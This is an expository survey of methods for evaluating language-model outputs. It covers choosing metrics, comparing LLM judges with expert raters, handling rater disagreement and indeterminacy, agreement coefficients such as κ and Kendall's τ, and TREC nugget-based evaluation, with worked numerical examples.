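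Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, compared grades from non-experts and language models with those from experts. Three administrative assistants each spent about five hours grading 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 per person. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the same number for 19 cents, and its grades were closer to the experts' by about 3% of the scale. On 48 answers about biology, three research assistants with at most introductory coursework in the subject did slightly worse than the model, but the difference could be due to chance. Three people per task is a very small sample, but the results don't support the idea that any human grader, expert or not, is better than a model.

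### A procedure for choosing

An evaluator can begin by splitting the criterion into parts and deciding which are necessary and which can be traded off. A part is necessary if no other quality can make up for its absence. For the filter assistant, "a short answer containing all the needed information" might split as follows.

| Part | Status | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Contains every needed fact | Necessary | Checklist, applied by an LLM judge |
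| Adds nothing that undermines those facts | Necessary | One more question for the judge, with people checking a sample |
| At most 60 words | Necessary | Word count |
| Shorter still | Can be traded off, for example against friendliness | Word count, reported separately |

The evaluator then has to decide which error does more harm. Suppose the evaluator has tried two metrics on 1,000 answers that experts have already judged. Metric A produces 40 false accepts and 20 false rejects. Metric B is stricter and produces 10 false accepts and 120 false rejects. A makes fewer mistakes overall, 60 against 130. But B avoids 30 false accepts and adds 100 false rejects, so B is the better choice if a false accept does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false reject. That is very likely if the answer gives the dose of a medicine, and unlikely if it is a draft that an employee will check anyway.

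Averaging the scores for separate parts lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on another, which is acceptable only for parts that can be traded off. For example, under Voorhees's F score at β = 1, the brief response that left out Christopher Reeve's treatment outscored the long one that included it. The alternative is a gate, which fails any answer that lacks a necessary part and scores the other parts only in answers that pass.

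Gates also compound grading mistakes. If a judge marks each item correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a complete answer passes a five-item gate 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a ten-item gate 60% of the time. An answer that lacks exactly one of five items passes only about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). Long gates therefore make sense mainly where false accepts are very harmful, and an evaluator should be sparing in marking items as necessary.

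### Metrics Reloaded

Medical imaging has a much more detailed procedure. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that a large international consortium developed through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions to reach a consensus. Maier-Hein and colleagues argued that the usual metrics often failed to reflect what biologists and doctors needed to know.

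The user starts by drawing up a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of what matters to the specialist (for example a structure's boundary, volume or centre), how large and complex the structures are, whether some classes are rare in the data, and whether the algorithm may find nothing. The user also assigns the task to one of four categories: classifying whole images, detecting objects, labelling every pixel, or labelling every pixel while keeping individual objects apart. The user then follows decision trees from the fingerprint to a set of suitable metrics. The last step covers applying those metrics to the data.

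Maier-Hein and colleagues designed the framework to prevent three kinds of mistake, which are easiest to see with invented numbers.

A metric designed for one category of task can hide failures in another. The Dice score is F1 computed on pixels. It equals twice the overlap between the marked region and the true one, divided by their combined size. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, and an algorithm marks the large one perfectly and misses the small one. Dice is 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,010) = 0.995, although the algorithm has missed half the tumours. If the doctor needs to find every tumour, the task is detection, and recall per tumour is only 0.5. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), likewise rejects metrics based on voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, for detection problems.

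A metric can be the wrong choice even if it belongs to the right category. For example, the same error lowers Dice more for a small structure than for a large one. Missing one pixel lowers the score to 0.86 if the structure has 4 pixels, but only to 0.999 if it has 400.

Averaging over the wrong unit is one way to misapply a metric. Suppose one patient contributes 90 images with an average score of 0.9 and another contributes 10 with an average of 0.5. The mean over images is 0.86 and the mean over patients is 0.70. The mean over patients is the appropriate estimate of how the algorithm will do on the next patient.

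The recommended metrics are specific to images, but the same mistakes occur with text. Word overlap is the wrong category of metric for the filter answers, because it measures wording when the question is about a fact. An average over all customers' messages mostly reflects the most common question, just as the mean over images mostly reflects the patient with the most images. The framework is supported by expert consensus and worked cases, which are weaker evidence than an experiment showing that people who used it chose better metrics than people who did not.

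### Official guidance for language models

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft released on 30 January. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Smith's (2026) *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* summarises the draft as advising evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the quality of interest directly or by proxy. Automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks and less well for subjective ones.

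Institutes from nine countries and the European Union have since built on the draft to produce *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A post by the UK's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (23 July 2026), describes it as the Network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and does not cover building new ones.

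The Network wants evaluators to explain clearly why they chose their metrics, to relate those metrics to their definition of what they are measuring, and to choose between recall and precision based on the evaluation's purpose. A company using AI to screen job applicants might favour recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision to filter out unqualified ones. Evaluators can use average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

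The Network also points out that the way of combining repeated attempts at one item changes what the score measures. Take a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and let it try five times:

- average over attempts: 0.60
- right at least once (known as pass@5): 0.99
- right at least three times: 0.68
- right every time: 0.08

A mathematician who can check each attempt may care about the 0.99. The 0.60 applies to a customer who asks once, and a company that needs the same correct answer every time should look at the 0.08.

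The document's most important warning is that a decision to grade automatically can create pressure to measure whatever is "readily machine-scoreable" and to prefer a proxy over the quality the evaluator cares about. In the filter example, the evaluator might keep the word count and drop "clear to a customer" because no program can check it. Bean and colleagues found that exact match is widely used, which is consistent with such pressure, although benchmark designers may also have chosen tasks for which exact match is the right metric. The Network recommends making automation an explicit decision and comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample of outputs.

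### Does splitting a criterion make grading more accurate?

The Network also advises evaluators to identify the components of what they are measuring and, where possible, measure them separately. Evaluators can do this with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which leaves the grader less room for interpretation and lets a developer see which item an answer failed. However, Dev and colleagues found that splitting the measurement often made language models worse graders, and they recommend a single rubric as the default.

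They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks with expert grades. In the single-rubric method, the model read the whole rubric and gave a score in one call. They tried two ways of splitting, each on only two of the benchmarks. The table gives the average error across the five models, measured as the distance from the experts' score relative to the length of the scale.

| Benchmark | Method of splitting | Error, single rubric | Error, split | Models that did better with splitting |
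|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Subcriteria written by a model | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
| Responses to harmful requests | Subcriteria written by a model | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |
| Answers about biology | One call per item on the experts' list | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | One call per item | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |

The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric on these models with a single rubric on weaker models. It therefore measures the advantage of a better grader, not the harm from splitting.

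For the essays and the harmful requests, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the human rubric into subcriteria. An algorithm then chose their weights to minimise the error on 85 artificial examples that another model wrote. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the error was 0.090 on artificial essays and 0.142 on real ones, although real essays may be harder to grade.

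The experts also scored in different ways. Essay graders gave one grade for their overall impression, which a weighted sum of parts may not reproduce. The rubric for harmful requests has conditions that override everything else. For example, if the request was for code, a response without code does not count, however harmful its text. A weighted sum can still give that response a middling score, whereas a metric that treated the condition as a gate would give it zero. This probably explains part of the large gap on that benchmark, though nobody has tested it.

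The biology benchmark is the closest to an ordinary checklist. Experts had written between 1 and 22 items for each question, each worth one point. The single rubric already contained this list, so the experiment compared grading the whole list in one call with grading each item in a separate call, rather than comparing a checklist with an overall grade. Separate calls helped the three smaller models, most clearly Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with separate calls, but the differences could be due to chance. Newer and stronger models may need separate calls even less, but the study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

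On the DNA logs, separate calls were worse for all five models. This may be because the steps of an order depend on one another, so it helps to judge the whole attempt at once.

These results count against having a model invent subcriteria and then adding up the scores with fitted weights, but they give little reason to avoid a list of needed facts written by experts, which the filter assistant requires. An evaluator could put the whole list into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each item, which keeps the detail developers want without a separate call for each item. Where experts judge an output as a whole, as with the essays, a single overall grade is the better starting point.

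## Expert judgement as the standard of comparison

Dev and colleagues measured a grader's error as its distance from the experts' score. By this measure, a grader that gives the right score where an expert was careless does worse than one that repeats the expert's mistake. How much this matters depends on whether the expert's rating is the success criterion itself, noisy evidence of some fact, or one defensible reading among several.

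### Three views of an expert rating

If a team wants an AI system to write code changes that a project's maintainer will merge, the maintainer's decision is the criterion, and a metric that marks a merged change as a failure is wrong by definition. Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, relays advice to developers from Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, to find one domain expert who answers "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?" with yes or no for each output and writes a critique explaining why. Husain prefers one expert to many because the scores stay consistent. This works if the expert has the final say on what counts as success. But even a single maintainer may treat two similar changes differently, and a metric tuned to one person will reproduce that person's quirks.

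Other ratings are evidence about a fact. How often a water filter needs changing, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and asking an expert is only a quick way to find out. If the expert's answer differs from the metric's result, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator can check the manual. Where there is no manual, several independent experts are better than one, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

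On some questions, competent experts can disagree without anyone being wrong. One may find "Fit a new filter once a quarter" clear, while another objects that some customers won't know how long a quarter is. In such cases, a metric's verdict is an error only if no competent expert would defend it. A majority vote among the experts would show which view is more popular, but not which is correct.

Evaluating the filter assistant can involve all three kinds of question at once: whether the manager of customer support will approve an answer, whether the interval is right, and whether the wording is clear. The evaluator should assign each rating to one of these kinds before seeing any results. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to dismiss the experts' ratings as noise whenever they disagree with a favoured metric.

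### Collecting usable ratings

An expert here is someone who knows what the criterion requires, and that is not always the person with the most technical knowledge. A doctor should check a dose, but a customer may know better than the engineer who designed a filter whether its instructions are clear. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recommend true specialists for metrics that need deep knowledge. They suggest that "near-experts", who know the wider field, may be the better standard for a judge that should predict how general users will rate an answer.

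A language model may not be a reliable substitute for a second expert. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, initially used a language model as one of its two annotators. That annotator assigned only three of the five available labels across fifty judgements, and the researchers replaced it with a person.

Raters should not know which system produced an output or how other graders rated it. A rater who has seen an LLM judge's verdict may go along with it, which will make the judge look more accurate than it is. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM judge's.

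*Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how models should respond to health misinformation, has a good procedure for keeping ratings independent. Three PhD students in health informatics practised on 10 examples, then rated 100 responses through separate links without discussing them. They went over the largest disagreements with a domain expert only after they had finished rating. The order matters because discussion tends to make raters agree. Evaluators should report agreement from before any discussion, as *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* does, because that figure measures how reliably people can apply the rubric on their own.

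Written instructions need testing too. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators rated the same 30 outputs on "scope adherence". One annotator marked a single output as below target and another marked 13, which the researchers attribute to different interpretations of the rubric. They also gave annotators five questions twice to see whether their answers changed. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. Raters who contradict themselves are careless or face a question they can't answer. If raters are individually consistent but disagree with one another, they probably need clearer instructions or hold different views.

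### Overall preferences or separate ratings

Experts can say which of two outputs they prefer, or they can rate each quality separately. Hwang and colleagues tried both on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. The benchmark's LLM judge scores four things:

- answer recall: the share of the needed points that the report covers
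- answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the four.

Five experts first ranked reports from three systems at a time by overall preference. Their rankings covered 200 questions and gave 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The two experts agreed on the winner, or on a tie, for 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's overall score matched the experts' preferences for 51.6%. The 55.0% is low partly because two experts are counted as disagreeing when one chose a winner and the other a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for these cases, but this is hard to reconcile with the 55.0%, since half credit for every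 disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%.

Kendall's τ between the benchmark and the experts was 0.40 for the six systems' averages and 0.25 for individual reports. Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the benchmark second. Without Elicit, τ for the systems' averages was 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect their blinding caused the discrepancy. They had put all the reports into the same format so that layout would not sway the experts, which may have made Elicit's reports harder to follow.

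The experts then rated each quality separately before giving an overall preference. Four of them served as near-experts, judging reports on 20 benchmark questions in or near their own fields. All five served as deep-experts, judging reports on 25 questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts' judgements on a pair of reports.

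| Benchmark's score | Near-experts' preference | Near-experts' rating of that quality | Deep-experts' preference | Deep-experts' rating of that quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

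Answer recall matches the experts' own ratings of completeness more than twice as often as it matches their preferences, which also depended on other things. An evaluator who had collected only preferences might well have thrown out a reasonable measure of completeness because it looked useless. The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness most closely, while another's depended much more on citations.

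Separate ratings help only if the experts and the metric rate the same thing. The experts in this study had chosen which claims to check for citations, and the LLM judge had often chosen others. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim, and in 85% of the disagreements the researchers were stricter. (These figures are for yes-or-no verdicts on single claims, so they are not comparable with the table.)

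Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is closer to near-experts than to deep-experts. The table is weak evidence for this. With only 60 and 75 pairs, the gap between 65.0% and 57.3% could easily be due to chance, and the two groups judged different questions and a partly different set of systems.

In a second, more informative follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. Both near-experts and deep-experts insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, and deep-experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. So even the experts who had disagreed with the judge did not consider most of these cases clear mistakes by the judge. However, some experts may have been right at first and been persuaded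 to stop insisting on their answer.

Agreement also depends on which outputs the evaluator compares. For the two most different systems, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and with the benchmark on 83.7%. For two of the best systems, which were similar in quality, they agreed with each other on 55.3% and with the benchmark on 43.4%. The benchmark, like the word-overlap metrics, worked better for identifying a weak system than for choosing between good ones.

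Separate ratings of three reports take about 90 minutes, against 45 to 50 for a preference alone. Hwang and colleagues recommend preferences for comparing whole systems and separate ratings for testing a particular metric. When the criterion is "a short answer containing all the needed information", this means asking experts whether any needed information is missing. Asking which answer they prefer would mix completeness with length, style and other qualities.

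The same distinction helps in reading a much larger study of nuggets, *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025). It used votes from Search Arena, a public site where users see answers from two search-equipped models, A and B, and pick the better one. GPT-4.1 listed about 12 nuggets per question and checked how many each answer contained. The researchers counted scores within 0.07 of each other as a tie. Model A had the higher nugget score in 938 of the 1,714 comparisons where voters preferred it (54.7%), and model B in 924 of the 1,761 where voters preferred it (52.5%).

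Across both groups, the nugget scores picked the voter's choice in 53.6% of battles, tied in 22.9% and picked the other answer in 23.5%. Because ties were possible, the 53.6% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. When the scores did pick a winner, it was the voter's choice 70% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which answer was better, it matched the voters more often, in 66% of these battles. But it hardly ever declared a tie, and the winners it picked matched the voter's choice no more often than the nugget scores' did (68%).

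The voters were site users rather than experts, and nobody asked them about completeness. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that fluency, headings, tables and how citations were presented may have influenced the votes. The study therefore shows that people tend to prefer answers with more of the relevant facts, but it provides little evidence of how well nugget scores measure completeness.

Some disagreements had no right answer. One user's entire query was "Potatoes". One model wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes and got the higher nugget score, but the voter preferred the other model's answer about varieties and cooking methods. The answer with the higher nugget score lost the vote for 19% of ambiguous queries, compared with 15% of queries that mainly required knowledge. There were only 196 ambiguous queries, so the difference could be due to chance.

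### When more than one rating is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two causes. An instruction may be ambiguous because it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, as with "Potatoes", or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

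The usual way to validate an LLM judge does not account for this. Each rater must choose one option (forced choice). The evaluator then combines the ratings of each item into one pooled label, usually the majority, mean or median, and selects the judge that matches the pooled labels most often.

Guerdan and colleagues would instead have raters mark every option they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a rater could then answer yes, no, or both. When raters must choose only one, a "yes" could mean "definitely yes" or "either would do". Adding a "maybe" option would fix this, as long as the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

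An invented example shows how forced choice can lead to selecting the worse judge. Experts and two LLM judges decide whether 100 replies to customers are rude. For 60 replies, the experts consider only one answer reasonable. For the other 40, they consider both answers reasonable but choose "no" when they have to pick. Judge A gets all 60 clear cases right and answers "yes" to the 40 borderline ones. Judge B gets 15 of the clear cases wrong and answers "no" to all the borderline ones.

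| Test | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the forced-choice labels | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that the experts consider reasonable | 100% | 85% |
| Right decisions, if the company blocks any reply that could reasonably count as rude | 100% | 45% |
| Right decisions, if it blocks only replies that are rude on every reasonable reading | 60% | 85% |

Forced choice would select B, although B is the only judge that makes indefensible mistakes. B is much worse if the company wants to be cautious, but better under the more lenient rule, because the company would then let the borderline replies through. To choose between the judges, the evaluator needs to know which cases are borderline, and forced-choice labels don't contain that information.

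In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their own method. This was the largest loss, and the typical one may be much smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three reasons why ratings vary: raters interpret an item differently, their attention lapses, or they have to pick one of several options that seem reasonable. The mathematical model assumes that all raters are equally prone to lapses and pick between reasonable options in the same way. This is convenient but probably false, since a cautious doctor torn between "safe" and "unsafe" will presumably choose "unsafe" more often than a less cautious one.

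### Inconsistent and mistaken experts

There is good evidence that experts often contradict one another and can be impressed by the wrong things, so a reader may doubt that they should be the standard of comparison. However, experts are not always inconsistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967.

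In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical answers. The judgements were made by 186 physicians, who assessed whether a response met a given criterion and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Excluding unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce this disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Because the typical case had only two graders, the data can't show how much of this was carelessness and how much was a real difference of opinion.

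Better test items should reduce disagreement a little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20%, for example, to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. An evaluator can add missing context to a test question, such as an age or a list of medicines. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing them would leave most of it in place.

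The usual way to reduce noise in ratings is to add raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists independently rated 360 responses to mental health prompts on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session, without knowing which model had written each response. Only about 27% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the responses. For the average of all three, the figure was 53%. By the standard formula, the average would need to include about 11 psychiatrists to reach 80%.

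That average might be stable without representing anyone's view. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for clarity about an AI's limits, and gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The average of 3 would suggest that these responses were mediocre, which neither psychiatrist thought.

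Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve, but the rubric could settle at least part of it by stating whether an explicit reminder is necessary. The psychiatrists would then probably agree much more, because someone else would have chosen between their views. Whoever defines the construct can legitimately make that choice openly, whereas averaging the psychiatrists' ratings makes it without disclosing it. The researchers chose three psychiatrists with different backgrounds, so the study shows that such conflicts occur but not how common they are.

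Other ratings suggested that the psychiatrists were judging on a general impression. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of a potential harm correlated at 0.914, although a severe harm can be very unlikely. Asking experts for separate ratings does not guarantee that they will judge each quality separately.

Averaging experts' ratings can also make a metric look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts agreed well on whether a response was soothing (a coefficient of 0.80) but poorly on a quality called "endorse" (0.40). The LLM judges' agreement with the experts' average was at least 0.63 on every quality. According to the study, this does not show that the judges outperformed the experts, because an average has less individual noise than either expert's ratings and is easier to match.

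Adjudication, in which the raters or a senior expert settle disagreements, works best for factual questions. On questions of values, it may only show who is the most persuasive. Some evaluators instead drop the items on which raters disagree, which makes the test easier. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their experts agreed, the benchmark's agreement with the experts rose from 51.6% to 62.4%.

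Items on which the experts agree are still useful for finding faults in a judge, because noise in the experts' labels is unlikely to explain a mismatch. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge matched the two experts' shared verdict in 84–96% of cases on most labels. On one label with four options, it matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four options into two raised this to 85.2%, so the judge could make the broad distinction but not the finer ones.

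None of this helps if the experts share a bias. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* is a rare case in which researchers could check. Experts had scored research ideas on paper, some by people and some by a language model. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers then carried out ideas assigned at random, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the scores for effectiveness:

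| Source of the idea | Score on paper | Score after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The experts' scores for the human ideas were about right on average, but their scores for the model's ideas were far too high. An automatic metric that rated the model's ideas lower would have differed from the experts but been closer to the later scores. The final difference between the two groups of ideas is not statistically significant, but scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones. The later scores are also expert opinions, though of work that had produced experimental results.

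Outcome data of this kind take a lot of work to collect, and carrying out the 43 ideas took roughly 4,400 hours. For many products, the outcome is much easier to observe. For example, a company can check whether customers who read the assistant's answer changed the filter or contacted support again. Even a small sample of outcomes can show which way the experts tend to err.

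## Measuring agreement between a metric and experts

Once the experts and the metric have scored the same answers, the evaluator can compare the two sets of scores. Several coefficients can summarise how well the scores agree, but one may suggest strong agreement where another suggests weak agreement on the same data. In the formulas below, x is the experts' score for an answer, y is the metric's score for it and n is the number of answers.

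| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | answers with the same verdict / n | How often do the metric and the experts give the same verdict? |
| Cohen's κ | (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | How much better is that than chance? |
| Krippendorff's α | 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement | How small are the disagreements compared with those that chance would produce? |
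| Pearson's r | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) | How close do the scores come to a straight line? |
| Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r on the ranks; without ties, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank | How similar are the two rankings? |
| Kendall's τ | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | How much more often do the rankings agree on a pair than disagree? |
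| Mean difference | Σ(y − x) / n | Is the metric more generous or stricter than the experts on average? |
| Bland and Altman's limits of agreement | mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences | How far apart are the two scores for one answer likely to be? |

Percentage agreement and κ suit verdicts such as pass and fail. The expected agreement in κ is the agreement that would result if the metric and the experts each assigned passes and fails at random in their usual proportions. Krippendorff's α works for verdicts or scores, with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is convenient when each expert rated only some of the answers. For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores, and the expected disagreement is calculated by pairing all the scores at random, regardless of who gave them. Both κ and α are 1 for perfect agreement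 and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Voorhees's pilot illustrates the two rank correlations. System G ranked fourth by her metric but sixth by the question authors' opinions, which shifted systems E and B by one place each. Spearman's ρ is therefore 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (8 × 63) = 0.93. The two rankings differ on 2 of the 28 pairs of systems, so Kendall's τ is (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86. τ is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1) / 2.

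### A perfect correlation and the wrong pass mark

Suppose experts score four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a metric scores them 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each metric score is half the experts' score plus 5, so r = 1. The order is also identical, so ρ and τ are 1 as well. But if the pass mark is 7, the experts pass one answer and the metric passes three. The other measures do show a problem:

- identical scores: 0%
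- identical pass/fail verdicts: 50%
- κ for the verdicts: 0.20
- α for the scores: 0.30
- mean difference: +2.5
- limits of agreement: about 0 to 5

A developer who only wants to know which answer is best can use this metric as it is, but one who wants to pass or fail answers has to change the pass mark first. An expert score of 7 corresponds to 8.5 on the metric, and with a pass mark of 8.5 the metric and the experts agree on all four answers. Real scores rarely fit a line this neatly, so the evaluator should set the new pass mark on one set of answers and check it on another.

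The mean difference is also a little misleading here, because the gap shrinks from 4 points on the worst answer to 1 on the best. Bland and Altman's method includes plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, which would show the gap shrinking.

### High agreement from a metric that accepts everything

If the experts accept 90 of 100 answers and the metric accepts all 100, agreement is 90%, even though the metric does not distinguish between answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

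κ also has a weakness, so it is not always the right choice. The table adds a second metric, which classifies 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones correctly.

| Metric and answers | Agreement | κ | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything; 90 good answers, 10 bad | 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right on 90% of each kind; 90 good, 10 bad | 90% | 0.59 | 1 | 9 |
| Right on 90% of each kind; 50 good, 50 bad | 90% | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |

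The second metric is equally accurate in both of its rows, but its κ falls from 0.80 to 0.59 when bad answers are rare. So κ values can't be compared between test sets with different shares of bad answers. The evaluator should also report what share of bad answers the metric caught (none for the first metric, 90% for the second) and what share of good ones it rejected. Those rates don't change just because the mix of answers does, and they show which kind of mistake the metric makes.

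### Single answers and whole systems

Evaluators can measure agreement on single answers (item level) or on each system's average score (system level). *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) does both for AutoNuggetizer, which automates the nugget method from Voorhees's pilot.

The test took place at TREC in 2024. The systems used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. The questions came from the logs of the search engine Bing, and answers could be up to 400 words long. AutoNuggetizer scores them in four steps:

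1. An automatic relevance grader, UMBRELA, picks out passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages and builds a list of up to 30 short facts, revising it as it goes.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact vital or okay, and the tool keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o compares each answer with the list and marks every nugget as "support", "partial support" or "not support".

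The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. Unlike Voorhees's F score, it takes no account of length.

NIST's assessors graded 45 runs on 56 questions, where a run is one system's answers to all the questions. For 36 questions, they edited a draft list of nuggets from GPT-4o, taking about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, taking about two and a half hours per question. They then marked the nuggets in each answer without seeing the model's marks. The table gives Kendall's τ between AutoNuggetizer's main score and the assessors' score on the 36 questions with edited lists.

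| What the evaluator compares | Everything automated | People edit the list, GPT-4o marks the answers | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the 45 runs | 0.887 | Also strong | Which system is better overall |
| Answers to the same question (τ averaged over questions) | 0.490 | 0.662 | Which of several answers to one question is best |
| All answers to all questions together | 0.328 | 0.599 | Which answers fall below a single pass mark |

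If there are no ties, a τ of 0.887 means the two methods put about 94% of the 990 pairs of runs in the same order and disagree on about 56 pairs. The other two figures for full automation correspond to agreement on about 75% and 66% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. These conversions are rough because many answers must have tied.

System-level agreement is higher partly because averaging reduces random error. If GPT-4o's errors on single answers are independent, the random error in an average over 36 questions is about one-sixth (1/√36) of the error on a single answer.

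An example answer, printed in full in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), shows what an item-level error can look like. The question was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", and one of GPT-4o's vital nuggets was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The answer mentions guns among the goods the rulers received, and later says they exchanged captives for goods that were often "luxury items or weapons". GPT-4o judged the nugget only partially supported, which adds nothing to the main score.

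GPT-4o was often this strict. On the edited lists, it labelled 27.2% of the nuggets it checked as fully supported, compared with 35.6% for the assessors. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label, out of three, at least 71% of the time, so κ was at least 0.5. As with the four invented answers, being too strict need not change how systems rank, but a pass mark based on the assessors' scores would be too high for scores from GPT-4o.

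Replacing the model's list with an edited one helped most when all the answers were compared together, probably because each question has its own list, which makes some questions harder than others. If the model and the assessors use different lists, they may disagree about which questions are hard. The automatic lists for these questions averaged 18.2 nuggets, and the edited lists averaged 14.1.

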